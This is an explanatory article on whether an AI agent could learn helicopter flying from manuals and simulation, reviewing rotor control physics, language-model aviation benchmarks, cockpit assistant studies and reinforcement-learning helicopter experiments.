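# Can an AI agent learn to fly a helicopter from manuals and a simulator? Physical skill, transfer to real machines, and reliability

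## What would it mean for an AI agent to learn to fly a helicopter?

A general AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model receives a goal, takes a step towards it (such as reading a file or running a program), gets the result and takes another step. The software around the model, called the harness, passes observations to the model, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. The same agent can work on a tax return or a robot arm, because it isn't designed for one particular machine.

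The question is whether an agent of this kind could learn a physical skill roughly as a student pilot starts to, by reading the manual and then practising in a simulator, a program that computes how a machine and its surroundings respond to control movements. Flying a helicopter is a good running example because the manuals are public and detailed, simulators exist, and a hovering helicopter will not stay in place unless someone or something keeps moving the controls.

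### The controls

American students can learn the basics from the *Helicopter Flying Handbook* (2019), the training manual of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. Its chapter *Helicopter Flight Controls* covers four controls.

- The collective is a lever in the pilot's left hand. Raising it increases the pitch of all the main rotor blades by the same amount (pitch here means the angle at which the blades are set), and the rotor lifts harder.
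- The cyclic is a stick, usually between the pilot's knees. It tilts the whole spinning rotor disc, and the helicopter moves in the direction of the tilt.
- The pedals change the pitch of the tail rotor blades. The engine turns the main rotor one way and the reaction, the torque, turns the body of the helicopter the other way, so the tail rotor has to push sideways to keep the nose pointing where the pilot wants it.
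- The throttle sets engine power, which has to match the drag on the blades if the rotor is to keep a constant speed.

None of these controls works alone. *Basic Flight Maneuvers*, another chapter of the FAA handbook, describes how a pilot corrects a drift to the right in a hover. The pilot moves the cyclic left. Some of the thrust that was holding the helicopter up now points sideways, so the helicopter sinks and the pilot raises the collective. The steeper blades create more drag, which slows the rotor, so the pilot opens the throttle. The added power increases torque and the nose starts to swing, so the pilot presses a pedal. The pedal changes how much power the tail rotor takes from the engine, which disturbs the rotor speed again. On many helicopters a governor, a device that senses rotor speed and adjusts the engine, takes over the throttle, but the pilot still has to coordinate the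 other three controls.

Wind makes this harder. To turn a hovering helicopter through a full circle to the left, the pilot starts with left pedal, adds more as the helicopter comes across the wind, then switches to right pedal as the tail passes through the wind and starts to swing round too fast. The pilot must also keep the cyclic tilted into the wind throughout, so the stick moves in a full circle relative to the cockpit as the nose turns.

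### Why a hover needs constant correction

If a gust tips a hovering helicopter to the right, no force arises to tip it back. *An Introduction to the Physical Aspects of Helicopter Stability* (Gessow and Amer, 1949), written for engineers with no training in stability theory, explains that this is because the rotor's thrust passes through the helicopter's centre of gravity whatever the tilt. The helicopter starts to slide to the right because the thrust now points partly that way.

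Only the slide produces a righting effect. Once the helicopter is moving sideways, the blade travelling into the oncoming air gets more lift than the blade travelling away from it, and the rotor disc tilts back against the motion. This rolls the body towards level. But as Gessow and Amer explain, the helicopter is still sliding when it gets level, so it keeps rolling until it leans left, then stops and slides back the other way. The aircraft is dynamically stable if each swing is smaller than the last, and dynamically unstable if each is larger.

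A conventional single-rotor helicopter in a hover belongs to the unstable kind. Sissingh (1948), in *Automatic Stabilisation of Helicopters*, put numbers on it for the Sikorsky R-4B, an early American helicopter. With the controls held still, he calculated, it swings back and forth with a period of 16 seconds and the size of the swing doubles every 5 seconds. At that rate a one-degree wobble becomes a 16-degree wobble in 20 seconds. (His equations describe small disturbances, so the later part of that growth is only a rough guide.)

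Navy Flight Manuals' *Stability And Control*, a US Navy training text, describes two further difficulties. The helicopter responds to the controls after a delay, and the rotor makes its own gusty air, so the pilot always has a new disturbance to correct. Because of the delay, students move the stick, see nothing happen, move it further, and then get the effect of both movements at once. The FAA lists this overcontrolling among the common errors of hovering. It advises pilots to take each correction off just before the helicopter stops moving, which requires them to anticipate where it is about to be.

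A machine can do this job, and the principle is old. Sissingh worked out what an ideal autopilot would have to do to steady the R-4B. At that helicopter's rotor speed his rule comes to roughly this:

rotor tilt = −(0.12 × body tilt + 0.13 × rate of tilting per second)

The autopilot leans the rotor against the body's tilt by about an eighth of the tilt angle, plus about an eighth of the rate at which that angle is growing. With this rule, a disturbance halves every 3 seconds. An autopilot that reacted only to the rate would slow the growth of the swings but could never stop it, and one that reacted too strongly to the rate would make the helicopter less stable again.

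Sissingh's rule is a simple example of a controller, a program (or, in his day, a mechanism) that turns sensor readings into control movements many times a second. His autopilot was hypothetical, acted with no time lag, and only had to hover. A computer that held a helicopter in a hover would not be remarkable in 2026. The open question is whether a general agent could develop such a controller by itself, for an aircraft that nobody had prepared for it, and whether the controller would work well outside the conditions in which the agent tried it.

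### The parts of a pilot's job

Keeping the aircraft steady is only one part of flying, though it looks like the hardest part to a beginner. The handbook treats flight controls, manoeuvres, emergencies and decision-making as separate subjects. It makes sense to separate them for an AI agent too, because an agent could be good at one and hopeless at another.

Procedures are the part of flying that relies most on book knowledge. A pilot has to know the checklist, get clearance from the tower, look up how high it is safe to hover, and compare the power in use with the power available at that day's temperature and altitude. Most of this is text and tables, and a delay of several seconds usually does no harm.

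Keeping the helicopter stable, by contrast, is continuous work, and hardly any of it is verbal. The FAA describes experienced pilots as feeling small deviations and correcting them before the helicopter has moved.

A pilot needs judgement to decide whether a principle in the book applies. In a strong wind, for example, the tail rotor may not have enough thrust to control a turn. For a helicopter whose main rotor turns anticlockwise seen from above, the FAA advises trying a quarter-turn to the left first, because that direction demands more of the tail rotor. If that works, a turn to the right will be controllable as well. The quarter-turn is a small test that the pilot can survive failing, but the pilot first has to notice that the wind is strong enough to make the test worthwhile.

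Emergencies require all of these in very little time. If the engine fails, the pilot can still glide down in autorotation, with air flowing up through the rotor to keep it turning. But the pilot has to recognise the failure, remember the procedure, choose somewhere to land and fly the aircraft accurately, all at once and perhaps from a few hundred feet.

### Three ways for an agent to operate a machine

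The language model can choose every action itself. The harness sends it a camera image or a row of instrument readings, the model outputs a control movement, the harness applies it, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to build anything beforehand, and the model can use what it has learned about helicopters at each step. The weakness is latency, the time between an observation and the action based on it. The helicopter keeps moving while the model computes, so its control movement is based on a situation that has already passed. This is the same problem that makes the student overcontrol, but the model's delay is longer.

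The model can instead write a control program that flies the helicopter. An agent working this way might find a rule like Sissingh's in a textbook, code it and run it in a simulator. If the helicopter swings about, the agent can change the rule's two numbers and try again. The language model then need not do anything during the flight. The program is fast, and short enough for an engineer to read and check, but it may fail in situations its author didn't allow for. For example, numbers that work for a hover may be wrong for fast forward flight.

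The remaining option is for the agent to train a policy and run it. A policy is a controller learned from data or practice rather than written by hand, and it is usually a neural network. The agent chooses or builds the simulator, writes the reward (a numerical score for flying well) and starts the training. The usual method, reinforcement learning, uses trial and error to improve the policy's score. A policy can handle more complicated behaviour than most people could write by hand, but an engineer cannot read it line by line to predict what it will do in a crosswind.

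When an agent writes a control program or trains a policy, saying that the agent "flies the helicopter" is shorthand for saying that it built the controller that does. The distinction matters for reliability because a clever agent can still build a poor controller, and a good controller stays good even if the agent later gets confused.

Many drones come with an autopilot that keeps them level and follows simple commands. An agent that tells such a drone to climb to three metres and wait shows some skill in giving commands, but it mostly isn't flying, because the people who built the autopilot supplied the skill of staying in the air. On video, this is hard to tell apart from an agent flying the drone itself.

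Combining a trained policy with a language model is possible and probably sensible. The policy could hold the hover while the language model reads the checklist and monitors the weather. This division works badly in emergencies, when the agent needs to apply the language model's knowledge as fast as the policy can act.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When somebody reports that an AI "learned to fly", the report could mean any of these:

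1. It worked once in simulation.
2. It works repeatedly in simulation.
3. It worked once on a real aircraft.
4. It works on a real aircraft often enough to carry people.

The later sections test each claim, and no evidence about one of them settles the next.

A single good run is weak evidence that an agent can fly reliably even in the simulator, because the agent can make many attempts and keep the best one. A controller that succeeds half the time has a better than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The success rate, the share of attempts that meet the test's stated goal, is more useful, but how much it shows depends on how hard that goal is. Staying in the air for a minute is much easier than staying within a metre of a marked point in a gusty wind.

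Even if a controller has an excellent success rate over thousands of simulated runs with different winds and loads, it still has to apply what it learned to a real machine, which is called sim-to-real transfer. The differences between the simulator and the machine that make the skill work worse are called the reality gap. More simulated runs don't close this gap, because every run contains the same mistakes about the aircraft.

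A simulator can predict the main effect of each control well and still get the side effects wrong, and helicopter pilots spend much of their time correcting those side effects. Fletcher (1995), in *Identification of Linear Models of the UH-60 in Hover and Forward Flight*, compared two of the best simulation models of the US Army's UH-60 Black Hawk with recordings from real hovering flight. Both models predicted the main responses well, such as how fast the helicopter rolls when the pilot moves the stick sideways, for control movements of up to about one and a half cycles a second. Both were deficient on the cross-effects, such as the roll that follows when the pilot moves the stick forwards or back. Engineers had seen similar errors in simulations of two other helicopters. Fletcher got a closer match through system identification, which fits a model's equations to data recorded on the real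 machine, but somebody has to fly the real machine first to collect that data. Simulators have had three decades to improve since then, so the size of these errors is a poor guide to the errors in a 2026 simulator.

A first successful flight on a real aircraft is an achievement because it shows that the controller coped with the differences between the simulator and that aircraft. But it shows this for only one load and one day's wind, quite possibly with a human ready to take over. The FAA warns students that no two helicopters perform the same way, even two of the same model. Carrying passengers also requires a failure rate far too low to measure in a handful of flights. Even a controller that crashes on one flight in ten has a 90% chance of completing its first flight without crashing.

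## How much of flying can an AI learn from written instructions?

The FAA's *Helicopter Flying Handbook* teaches helicopter flying in general. A pilot's operating handbook, the manufacturer's manual for one type of aircraft, sets limits such as the highest permitted airspeed and the permitted range of rotor speeds. It also has checklists for normal flight, emergency procedures, and tables showing how the aircraft performs at different weights, temperatures and altitudes. A language model can read all of this because it is text and numbers, but very little of it concerns what the pilot's hands and feet do.

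Emergency checklists can give a pilot a target without explaining how to reach it. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces clauses from the handbooks of two light aeroplanes, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44 Seminole. If the Cessna's engine fails just after take-off, the first item is an airspeed of 70 knots with the flaps up (flaps are hinged panels on the wing that add lift and drag). To reach that speed, the pilot has to push the nose down by an amount that depends on how steeply the aeroplane was climbing, watch the airspeed, and ease off before it reaches 70. When one of the Piper's propellers spins too fast, one step is to set the throttle "AS REQUIRED to remain below 2700 rpm". The pilot has to read the gauge and move the lever until the number is right.

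Manufacturers can leave out how far to move the controls because they write for licensed pilots. A fixed number would usually be wrong anyway, since the right movement depends on the aircraft's weight, its speed and the wind at that moment.

Flying takes two sorts of knowledge. Procedural knowledge is knowing which action to take, in what order and under what conditions. (Psychologists often use "procedural" for wordless skills such as riding a bicycle, but in aviation a procedure is a list of steps.) Motor knowledge is knowing how far and how fast to move a control in response to what the aircraft is doing. Motor knowledge can be written down. Sissingh's autopilot rule for the R-4B, for example, consists of two numbers that convert tilt into control movement. But he had to calculate those numbers for that helicopter, and a handbook doesn't contain them.

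### An engine failure, step by step

If the engine of a light helicopter stops in cruising flight, the pilot can glide down in autorotation but has little time to set up the glide. The blades are still at the steep angle they needed for cruising, so their drag slows the rotor as soon as the engine stops driving it. At a given blade angle, lift varies roughly with the square of rotor speed, so a rotor that has lost 10% of its speed has lost about 19% of its lift. On a helicopter with light blades, a delay of a second or two can make it impossible to regain control of the rotor speed.

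Lowering the collective flattens the blades and cuts their drag enough for the descent to keep the rotor turning.

| Step | What text can give | What it leaves to practice |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the failure | The signs: the nose swings left, the engine noise drops, rotor speed falls | Noticing them at once, and telling them apart from a gust |
| Lower the collective | The direction, the urgency and the permitted range of rotor speed | How quickly to lower it, and when to raise it a little as the rotor speeds up again |
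| Press the right pedal | The direction and the aim, which is to stop the nose swinging | How far, which depends on how much power the engine was producing |
| Set the glide with the cyclic | The target airspeed | The size of each movement, and when to take it off |
| Choose somewhere to land | Glide distances, and the advice to land into the wind | Judging whether a particular field is within reach |

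A written list also puts the steps in sequence, but the pilot makes most of these movements together. Lowering the collective in forward flight tends to drop the nose, and the loss of engine torque swings it to the left, so the pilot corrects with cyclic and pedal while still lowering the collective. Someone who finished each step before starting the next would be late on every step after the first.

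An agent could turn the middle column into a program fairly directly, starting with a line that lowers the collective when rotor speed drops. To program the right-hand column, it would need numbers, such as how much pedal to apply for a given rate of swing, which it would have to calculate or find in a simulator.

### Emergency procedures from memory

AeroCopilotBench tests the procedural part of flying, though for aeroplanes. Yuan and colleagues took 12 emergency procedures from the two handbooks and turned them into 73 tasks by varying details such as which engine had failed and how the switches were set at the start. The language model works in a simulated cockpit, where it can read instruments and set switches and levers. It can't directly change facts such as whether an engine is running or a fire is burning. The software changes those only after the model has taken the steps that the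 handbook requires.

An attempt succeeds only if the model achieves every goal of the procedure without breaking a safety rule at any point. The researchers call the share of attempts that succeed the safety-gated success rate. They wrote 259 safety rules across the 73 tasks, all based on handbook clauses. A model that opens the cabin vents during a fire fails the attempt even if it then closes them, and it gets no warning when it makes the mistake.

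The researchers ran 12 models three times on each task, for 2,628 attempts in all. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, at 72.6%, and the weakest model managed 12.3%. In two-thirds of the 1,604 failed attempts, the model achieved the critical outcomes but left another part of the procedure undone. In 20 others, the model completed the whole procedure and failed only because it broke a safety rule.

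GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three runs on 53.4% of the tasks. If it had a 72.6% chance of success on every task and the runs were independent, that figure would be about 38% (0.726³). The actual figure is higher because its failures cluster on particular tasks, as do those of the other leading models.

| Model | Success rate | All three runs, if failures were independent | All three runs, measured |
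|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 38% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 21% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 20% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 15% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.1% | 10% | 28.8% |

If the clustering were complete, each model would always pass some tasks and always fail the rest, and the first and last columns would be equal. They are fairly close for Qwen3.7 Max but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 159 successes. The 39 tasks it always passed account for 117 of them. The other 42 came from the remaining 34 tasks, with at most two per task, so it had both passes and failures on at least 21 of the 73 tasks.

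The two kinds of failure need different remedies to make a model reliable. Testing can find a task that a model always fails, and an operator can then avoid using the model for it. A step that the model misses one time in three is harder to find by testing.

GPT-5.6 Sol handled an engine fire correctly in all six attempts in the Cessna (three at each of two tasks), but in only one of twelve attempts in the Piper. All 12 models did better on the Cessna fire. The two procedures differ in more than aircraft type, but the results show that knowing what to do in one aeroplane doesn't guarantee knowing it in another.

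Yuan and colleagues then read all 557 failed attempts by four of the models, not including GPT-5.6 Sol. The most common fault, in 54.4% of these attempts, was skipping a step or undoing a correct setting for no visible reason. The model had handled the same item properly in another run, so it had the knowledge but didn't apply it reliably. In 39.1% of the attempts, the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook, and several models gave some of the same reasons. For a Piper engine fire, three of the four models tried to starve the fire of air by closing the cowl flap, a panel that lets cooling air through the engine compartment. The Piper handbook requires the flap to be open.

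In one electrical fire in the Cessna, DeepSeek V4 Pro left the standby battery on because that is its normal position, so the fire kept burning. It checked the warning panel five times and read "ELECTRICAL FIRE" each time, but decided the light might stay on until the system was reset. It then opened the vents, restored the power and declared the job finished.

Stronger general ability helps less with this sort of mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 40% of the time on the 20 tasks from procedures in which the models shared a mistaken reason, and 80% of the time on 20 other tasks that the four weakest models found equally hard.

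The benchmark deliberately leaves out the motor part of flying. The model acts as the pilot monitoring, the crew member who watches the instruments and operates the systems, while an imaginary captain flies the aeroplane. When a procedure requires a glide speed, the model sets a target, and the captain is assumed to be able to fly it. Each attempt is limited to 48 turns but is not timed. The models had no handbook or checklist to consult, so they relied on what they had retained from training. The 12 models tested included no Anthropic model and none of the flagship models released in September 2026, so the best score is an outdated estimate of what the best models can do.

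### Aviation facts and the motion of an aircraft

Multiple-choice tests are a poor substitute for this kind of trial. Yuan and colleagues also gave six of the models they tested 1,200 multiple-choice questions on aviation. The models scored between 74% and 89%, but their success rates in the cockpit ranged from 12% to 59%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B had about the same knowledge score, but their success rates were 46.1% and 18.7%.

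In *Pre-Flight*, Brooker and Hughes (2026) gave 44 models a larger quiz of 300 multiple-choice questions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got 82.7% right, up from about 75% for the best model in early 2025. Brooker and Hughes compare this with roughly 95% for human experts, but that figure comes from a small, informal quiz at a trade conference in which people answered only some of the questions. Half the questions are about ground operations at airports and most of the rest are about regulations, so a pilot could score badly and still fly well. Brooker and Hughes also found that their answer key was wrong on two questions about US rules that every model had failed, and they suspect it is wrong on a few others. The models do seem to have gaps in detailed regulatory knowledge, but the size of the gap between them and human experts is uncertain.

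Predicting where an aircraft is about to be is a closer test of motor knowledge. Helicopter students have to learn to do this so that they can remove a control correction before the aircraft stops moving. For *PilotBench*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded real flights by two types of light aeroplane and cut them into 708 segments. They gave 41 language models the recent flight data and had them predict the aeroplane's position and attitude (how it is tilted and pointed) one step ahead.

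The best of the 41 had an average error of 9.54. This measure pools all the predicted quantities, so it is useful for comparing methods but has no simple physical meaning. In a second comparison, FlightPatchNet, a conventional forecasting network, had an average error of 7.01, while the language models ranged from 11.28 to 13.59. The gap was widest during climb and approach, when height, speed and the aeroplane's configuration all change at once. In those phases, the language models' error rose above 13, while FlightPatchNet's stayed below 8.

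When Wu and colleagues had the models reason through the physics of flight before answering, safety violations in the predictions fell by about a quarter. Showing the models worked examples did more for numerical accuracy. This roughly fits the idea that verbal reasoning is good for staying within limits and data are better for getting amounts right, but a few prompts on a few models are weak evidence for such a general claim.

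Most of the language models in PilotBench date from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and newer ones may well predict better. None of them controlled an aircraft, real or simulated. A general agent doesn't have to make the forecasts itself, since it can write or train a conventional forecaster and use that.

### Giving the model the manual

An obvious objection to AeroCopilotBench is that a sensible operator would give the agent a manual rather than make it work from memory. The usual way to do this is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software splits the documents into passages, finds those most relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt.

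In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested such a system on 23 pilots in a flight simulator. One group could consult Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, which had access to the aircraft's manuals, airfield information and instructional videos. The other group had LISA, an assistant the researchers had built for the purpose. LISA compares the aircraft's state with reports of past accidents and gives short warnings without being asked. The pilots flew a Beech G36, a single-engine aeroplane, at its maximum weight from a hot mountain airport, in conditions modelled on real fatal accidents.

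In the first scenario, the engine was not producing full power, and the only sign was a reading of 2,500 rpm instead of the normal 2,650 to 2,700. The right decision was to abandon the take-off. Nobody in the Claude group abandoned it, and all of them crashed. In the LISA group, 80% avoided the accident.

In the second scenario the engine worked properly, but the pilots had to choose the safer runway and take off with the flaps up. That flap setting follows from the aircraft's 419-page handbook, but most pilots learn to use a little flap because training aircraft usually take off better that way. Everyone with LISA climbed safely over the mountains, compared with 36% of the Claude group. Only two pilots in the Claude group consulted the model during this scenario. It recommended the wrong flap setting to both, one that works for most training aircraft, and both crashed.

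The researchers present these as the first simulated crashes caused by a language model's false statements, but the numbers are too small to be sure of the cause. Of the nine pilots in the group who didn't consult the model in that scenario, five also crashed. LISA's success doesn't show that it made better use of the manual, because LISA gave its advice at the right moment, whereas Claude answered only when asked. The study does show that a model can have the correct document available and still give the generic answer. As with closing the cowl flap in the Piper, the error is to apply what is true of most aircraft to one that differs. A 2026 model might make this error less often, but neither study tested a current model with access to the handbook.

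There is less evidence so far for other assistants of this type. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connects GPT-4o to a simulated Airbus A320neo. When a warning comes on, the software sends the model the flight data, the weather, nearby airports and the ten most relevant passages from the manuals. Three professional pilots tried it in two emergencies and liked its suggestions about where to divert. The researchers noticed that pilots who followed the advice resolved the situation faster, but did not report a success rate.

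The same Stanford laboratory has since tried an assistant in a real aircraft. Beach reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two emergency scenarios, once with the assistant on an iPad and once without. In January 2026 the team was still analysing the results. In both projects a human pilot flew and could ignore the advice.

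A more direct experiment would be to repeat AeroCopilotBench with the handbook available to the model. This would probably prevent many of the reasoned departures from the handbook, since the model could read the correct clause. It might also reduce forgotten steps, which is why human crews read checklists aloud instead of relying on memory. But a model may still not act on the right text when it has it, since DeepSeek V4 Pro read a fire warning five times and explained it away.

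### Pibot, the robot that reads the manual

Pibot, a humanoid robot from KAIST, a South Korean technical university, comes closest to the idea of learning to fly from a book. It sits in an ordinary pilot's seat and works the controls with its hands and feet, so the aircraft needs no modification. News coverage made it sound as if the question were settled, with headlines such as BGR's *Humanoid PIBOT Robot Can Fly A Plane After Just Reading The Manual*.

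The university's claims were narrower. KAIST's *World’s First Humanoid Pilot, “PiBot”* announced that the robot could start the engine, taxi, take off, cruise and land in a flight simulator, and that a test in a real light aircraft would follow. It credited language-model technology with recalling the operating manual and emergency procedures, and treated precise control of the arms and hands as a separate ability. In Inquirer's *Korean scientists created the first AI humanoid pilot*, project leader David Hyunchul Shim explained that a simpler predecessor from 2016 could not learn anything from a manual. So the language model added knowledge from manuals to an existing line of robots. The announcement does not suggest that Pibot worked out from the manual how far to pull the stick.

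*Toward Fully Autonomous Aviation*, a robotics magazine article by Min, Kang and colleagues (2025), describes the system and won the magazine's best paper award in June 2026. KAIST's *Humanoid Robot Pilot PIBOT Wins Best Paper Award* (2026) includes a photograph of the robot operating the instruments and control stick of a real light aircraft, a KLA-100. It reports no flight in that aircraft and no success rates, and describes a second version of the robot as still in development.

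Pibot's latest reported trial was on a ship simulator. KAIST's *Prof. David Hyunchul Shim’s Team Successfully Demonstrates Naval Vessel Steering* reports that the robot spent an hour as helmsman at a South Korean navy training centre on July 23, 2026. An officer gave spoken orders, such as a rudder angle and a new heading, and the robot repeated the order, turned the wheel and reported when the ship was on course. The university called the trial a success, but the team had yet to analyse how quickly the robot responded and how precisely it steered, which would show how good its motor skill is. A helmsman also has far more time to respond than a helicopter pilot.

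## How does practice in a simulator produce a flying skill?

A program can practise thousands of times in a simulator without breaking anything, and so learn how large each control movement should be, which a handbook leaves out. The best-documented helicopter example is a series of experiments that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley ran with small unmanned helicopters between 2003 and 2010. The experiments did not use language models, but they are still useful because the researchers tested the resulting programs on real helicopters and reported what failed as well as what worked.

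### State, action, dynamics and reward

*Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Kim and colleagues, 2003) describes how the team got a 3.6-metre-long Yamaha R-50 helicopter to hover by itself. To treat hovering as a reinforcement learning problem, they had to define four things.

- The state describes the helicopter at one moment. For the R-50 it was 12 numbers: position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation, each in three directions.
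- The action is what the controller does at that moment. Here it was four numbers, two for the cyclic and one each for the collective and the tail rotor, which the controller chose 50 times a second.
- The dynamics model is the core of the simulator. It takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, with some random noise added for everything the model leaves out.
- The reward is a score for each moment of the flight.

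Ng and colleagues' reward consisted entirely of penalties, for being away from the hover point, for moving, for facing the wrong way and for large control inputs. Later Stanford work also penalised abrupt changes in the controls. A simplified version looks like this:

reward = −(distance² + speed² + w × change in controls²)

Distance is in metres, speed is in metres per second, and the weight w sets how much a jerky control movement lowers the score. The best possible score is zero, which a helicopter gets by staying exactly on the spot with the controls still.

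The aim of training is to find the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards over the whole flight:

E[R(s₀, u₀) + R(s₁, u₁) + … + R(s_H, u_H)]

Here s is the state, u is the action, H is the last step, and E means the average over all possible random disturbances. The reward is added up over the whole flight because an action that loses points at first can save more later. Suppose a helicopter is 2 metres from its hover point, and count the reward once a second, ignoring the controls. Staying put loses 4 points a second, or 40 points over ten seconds. Flying back at 1 metre per second loses 5 points in the first second, 2 in the second and none after that, for a total of 7. A controller that maximised only the next second's reward would never set off, because moving loses one more point than waiting in that second.

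### What "practice" consists of

The policy for the R-50 was a small neural network. The researchers chose which readings influenced which control. For example, an error in the forward direction affected the fore-and-aft cyclic. Training then set the strength of each connection.

A computer then flew each candidate policy through 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds each and averaged the scores. It changed the connection strengths slightly, repeated the 30 flights and kept the change if the average improved. The resulting skill is a list of numbers. Sissingh calculated the two numbers in his autopilot rule, but the computer found the R-50's by trial and error.

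Ng and colleagues tested every candidate policy in the simulator against the same 30 sets of random disturbances, fixed in advance, and ordinary trial and error then worked. When each simulated flight had fresh disturbances, the search found no reasonable controller. The same policy got a different score each time, so a higher score could reflect calmer conditions rather than a better policy.

The policy kept the real R-50 stable on its first flight and held it steadier than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha to fly that model. An earlier team had used a different learning method on the same helicopter, but their controller worked in simulation and not on the real helicopter. Ng and colleagues warn against judging the other method by this result.

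### Building the simulator from real flights

Trial and error can only find what works in the dynamics model, so the model has to be close to the real helicopter. Ng and colleagues had a human pilot fly the R-50 while a computer recorded the helicopter's state and the pilot's control inputs. They fitted the model to 339 seconds of this recording and kept another 140 seconds to test it. This process, called system identification, also gave Fletcher a closer match for the Black Hawk.

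The fitting is easiest to follow in a later and simpler model. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), predicted the vertical acceleration of a 6-kilogram aerobatic model roughly like this:

vertical acceleration = gravity + A × vertical speed + C × collective + E × total speed + D

The recording of the pilot's flight gives the acceleration, the speeds and the collective at thousands of moments. Linear regression then finds the values of A, C, D and E that bring the predicted accelerations closest to the recorded ones. The E term accounts for the extra lift that a rotor gets when the helicopter flies out of its own downwash into undisturbed air.

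Some of the fitted numbers applied only to that one helicopter. The researchers had attached sensors that moved its centre of gravity backwards, so extra thrust from the main rotor tipped the nose as well as lifting the helicopter. They had to add a term for this effect, which no manufacturer's manual could have included because the researchers' own equipment caused it.

### Fly, correct the model, fly again

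A model fitted to one set of flights may be wrong about the flights that a new controller makes. Abbeel and colleagues therefore used a loop:

1. A human pilot flies the manoeuvre, and the researchers fit a dynamics model to the recording.
2. An optimisation program finds a controller that works in the model.
3. The researchers try the controller on the real helicopter. If it flies well, they stop. If it doesn't, they use the new flight data to improve the model and go back to step 2.

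They never needed more than three rounds. The first model was good enough for flips and rolls, but the funnel, in which the helicopter flies sideways round a circle while tilted steeply, needed two rounds of correction.

The loop is efficient because each failed flight collects data in the conditions that the model got wrong. Other learning algorithms of the time explored by deliberately steering towards states that the model predicted badly. Abbeel and colleagues rejected these algorithms because a helicopter will crash if its controls aren't chosen to fly it well, so every test flight in their loop is a real attempt at the manoeuvre.

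Step 2 in this work involved less trial and error than the hover did. If a machine's dynamics are linear (its response is proportional to its state and to the control input) and the penalties are squares, mathematicians have a method for calculating the best controller directly. It takes the form

control correction = −K × error

where K is a table of numbers saying how strongly each control should respond to each kind of error. Sissingh's rule has the same form with a very small table. A helicopter in a flip is far from linear, so the program approximates the dynamics as linear around a planned path, calculates K for each moment, simulates the flight that results, and repeats the approximation around the new path.

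The researchers still had to choose the reward, which had 24 terms. The controller flew well only if the terms' weights were in the right proportions. The researchers first tried an algorithm that infers the weights from a pilot's flying, but many of the weights it suggested along the way were unsafe to try on the helicopter. They then compared the controller's flights with the pilot's and adjusted by hand the weights of the terms that differed most.

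### Learning a manoeuvre from imperfect demonstrations

A hover is easy to specify because the target never moves. An aerobatic manoeuvre needs a target position, speed and angle for every instant, and the sequence has to be physically possible. The Stanford researchers repeatedly tried and failed to write such a sequence by hand for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings back and forth with its tail pointing at the ground.

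Abbeel, Coates and Ng, in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), got the target from their pilot instead. They recorded about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre and usually kept the best five. Even an expert never flies a manoeuvre perfectly, but the mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, so several flawed attempts together give good evidence of what the pilot was trying to do.

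Simply averaging the demonstrations doesn't work. Suppose that one second into a flip, the helicopter is upright in one demonstration, with the rotor pushing it up, and upside down in another, with the blade angle reversed so that the rotor still pushes it up. Averaging the two gives no thrust at that moment, which matches neither demonstration and would make the helicopter fall.

The algorithm treats each demonstration as a noisy copy of one hidden, ideal flight, with its timing stretched or squeezed. It starts with a guess at the ideal flight, matches each moment of each demonstration to the most similar moment of the guess, and then recalculates the ideal flight from the matched recordings. It repeats the matching and recalculation until the estimate stops changing. The ideal flight must also fit the dynamics model, and the researchers could add advice like an instructor's, such as that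 a flip should stay in one place. Using a target flight computed this way, the helicopter flew the tic-toc on its first attempt.

The matched demonstrations also improved the simulator. A helicopter stirs up the air around it, which affects how it flies next. The model had no variable for the air's motion, and in some violent manoeuvres its predictions of vertical acceleration were off by up to three times the acceleration due to gravity. But the error at each point in a manoeuvre was much the same every time, so the researchers could measure it and correct for it. On the first automatic flight of a full aerobatic routine, the average position error was 3.29 metres. After they added data from the automatic flights, it fell to 1.75 metres. The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

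Abbeel and colleagues also automated autorotation, the emergency landing without engine power that every helicopter pilot has to practise. Their controller landed a model helicopter this way 25 times out of 25 without damage, though a controller that failed one landing in ten would still have about a 7% chance of the same result. A manual could have supplied some of the plan, such as a target rotor speed and glide speed. But the flare, the last-moment manoeuvre that stops the descent, was too difficult to specify by hand, so the researchers used a slowed-down version of their pilot's best flare.

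### What a manual and a generic simulator leave out

Each of these results started with a skilled pilot flying the helicopter that the computer would later fly. *Autonomous inverted helicopter flight via reinforcement learning* (2004), by Ng, Coates and colleagues, is part of the same series and used 391 seconds of pilot data for its upside-down hover.

| Task | What the pilot flew first | Result on the real helicopter |
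|---|---|---|
| Hover (2003) | 339 seconds, plus 140 to test the model | Steadier than a licensed pilot |
| Inverted hover (2004) | 391 seconds | Sustained hover upside down |
| Flips and rolls (2006) | 5 minutes, all of it upright | Repeated flips and rolls without a pause |
| Autorotation (2008) | 10 minutes of autorotations and 10 minutes with the engine on | 25 landings without damage |
| Aerobatic routines (2010) | 20 minutes, plus about 10 demonstrations | As good as the pilot or better |

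A few minutes of the right flight data can help a machine learner a lot, but a general agent with a manual and an off-the-shelf simulator doesn't have that data. Abbeel and colleagues wrote in 2010 that no textbook model accurately predicts how a helicopter will behave from its dimensions and specifications alone, so at least part of the dynamics model has to come from flight data.

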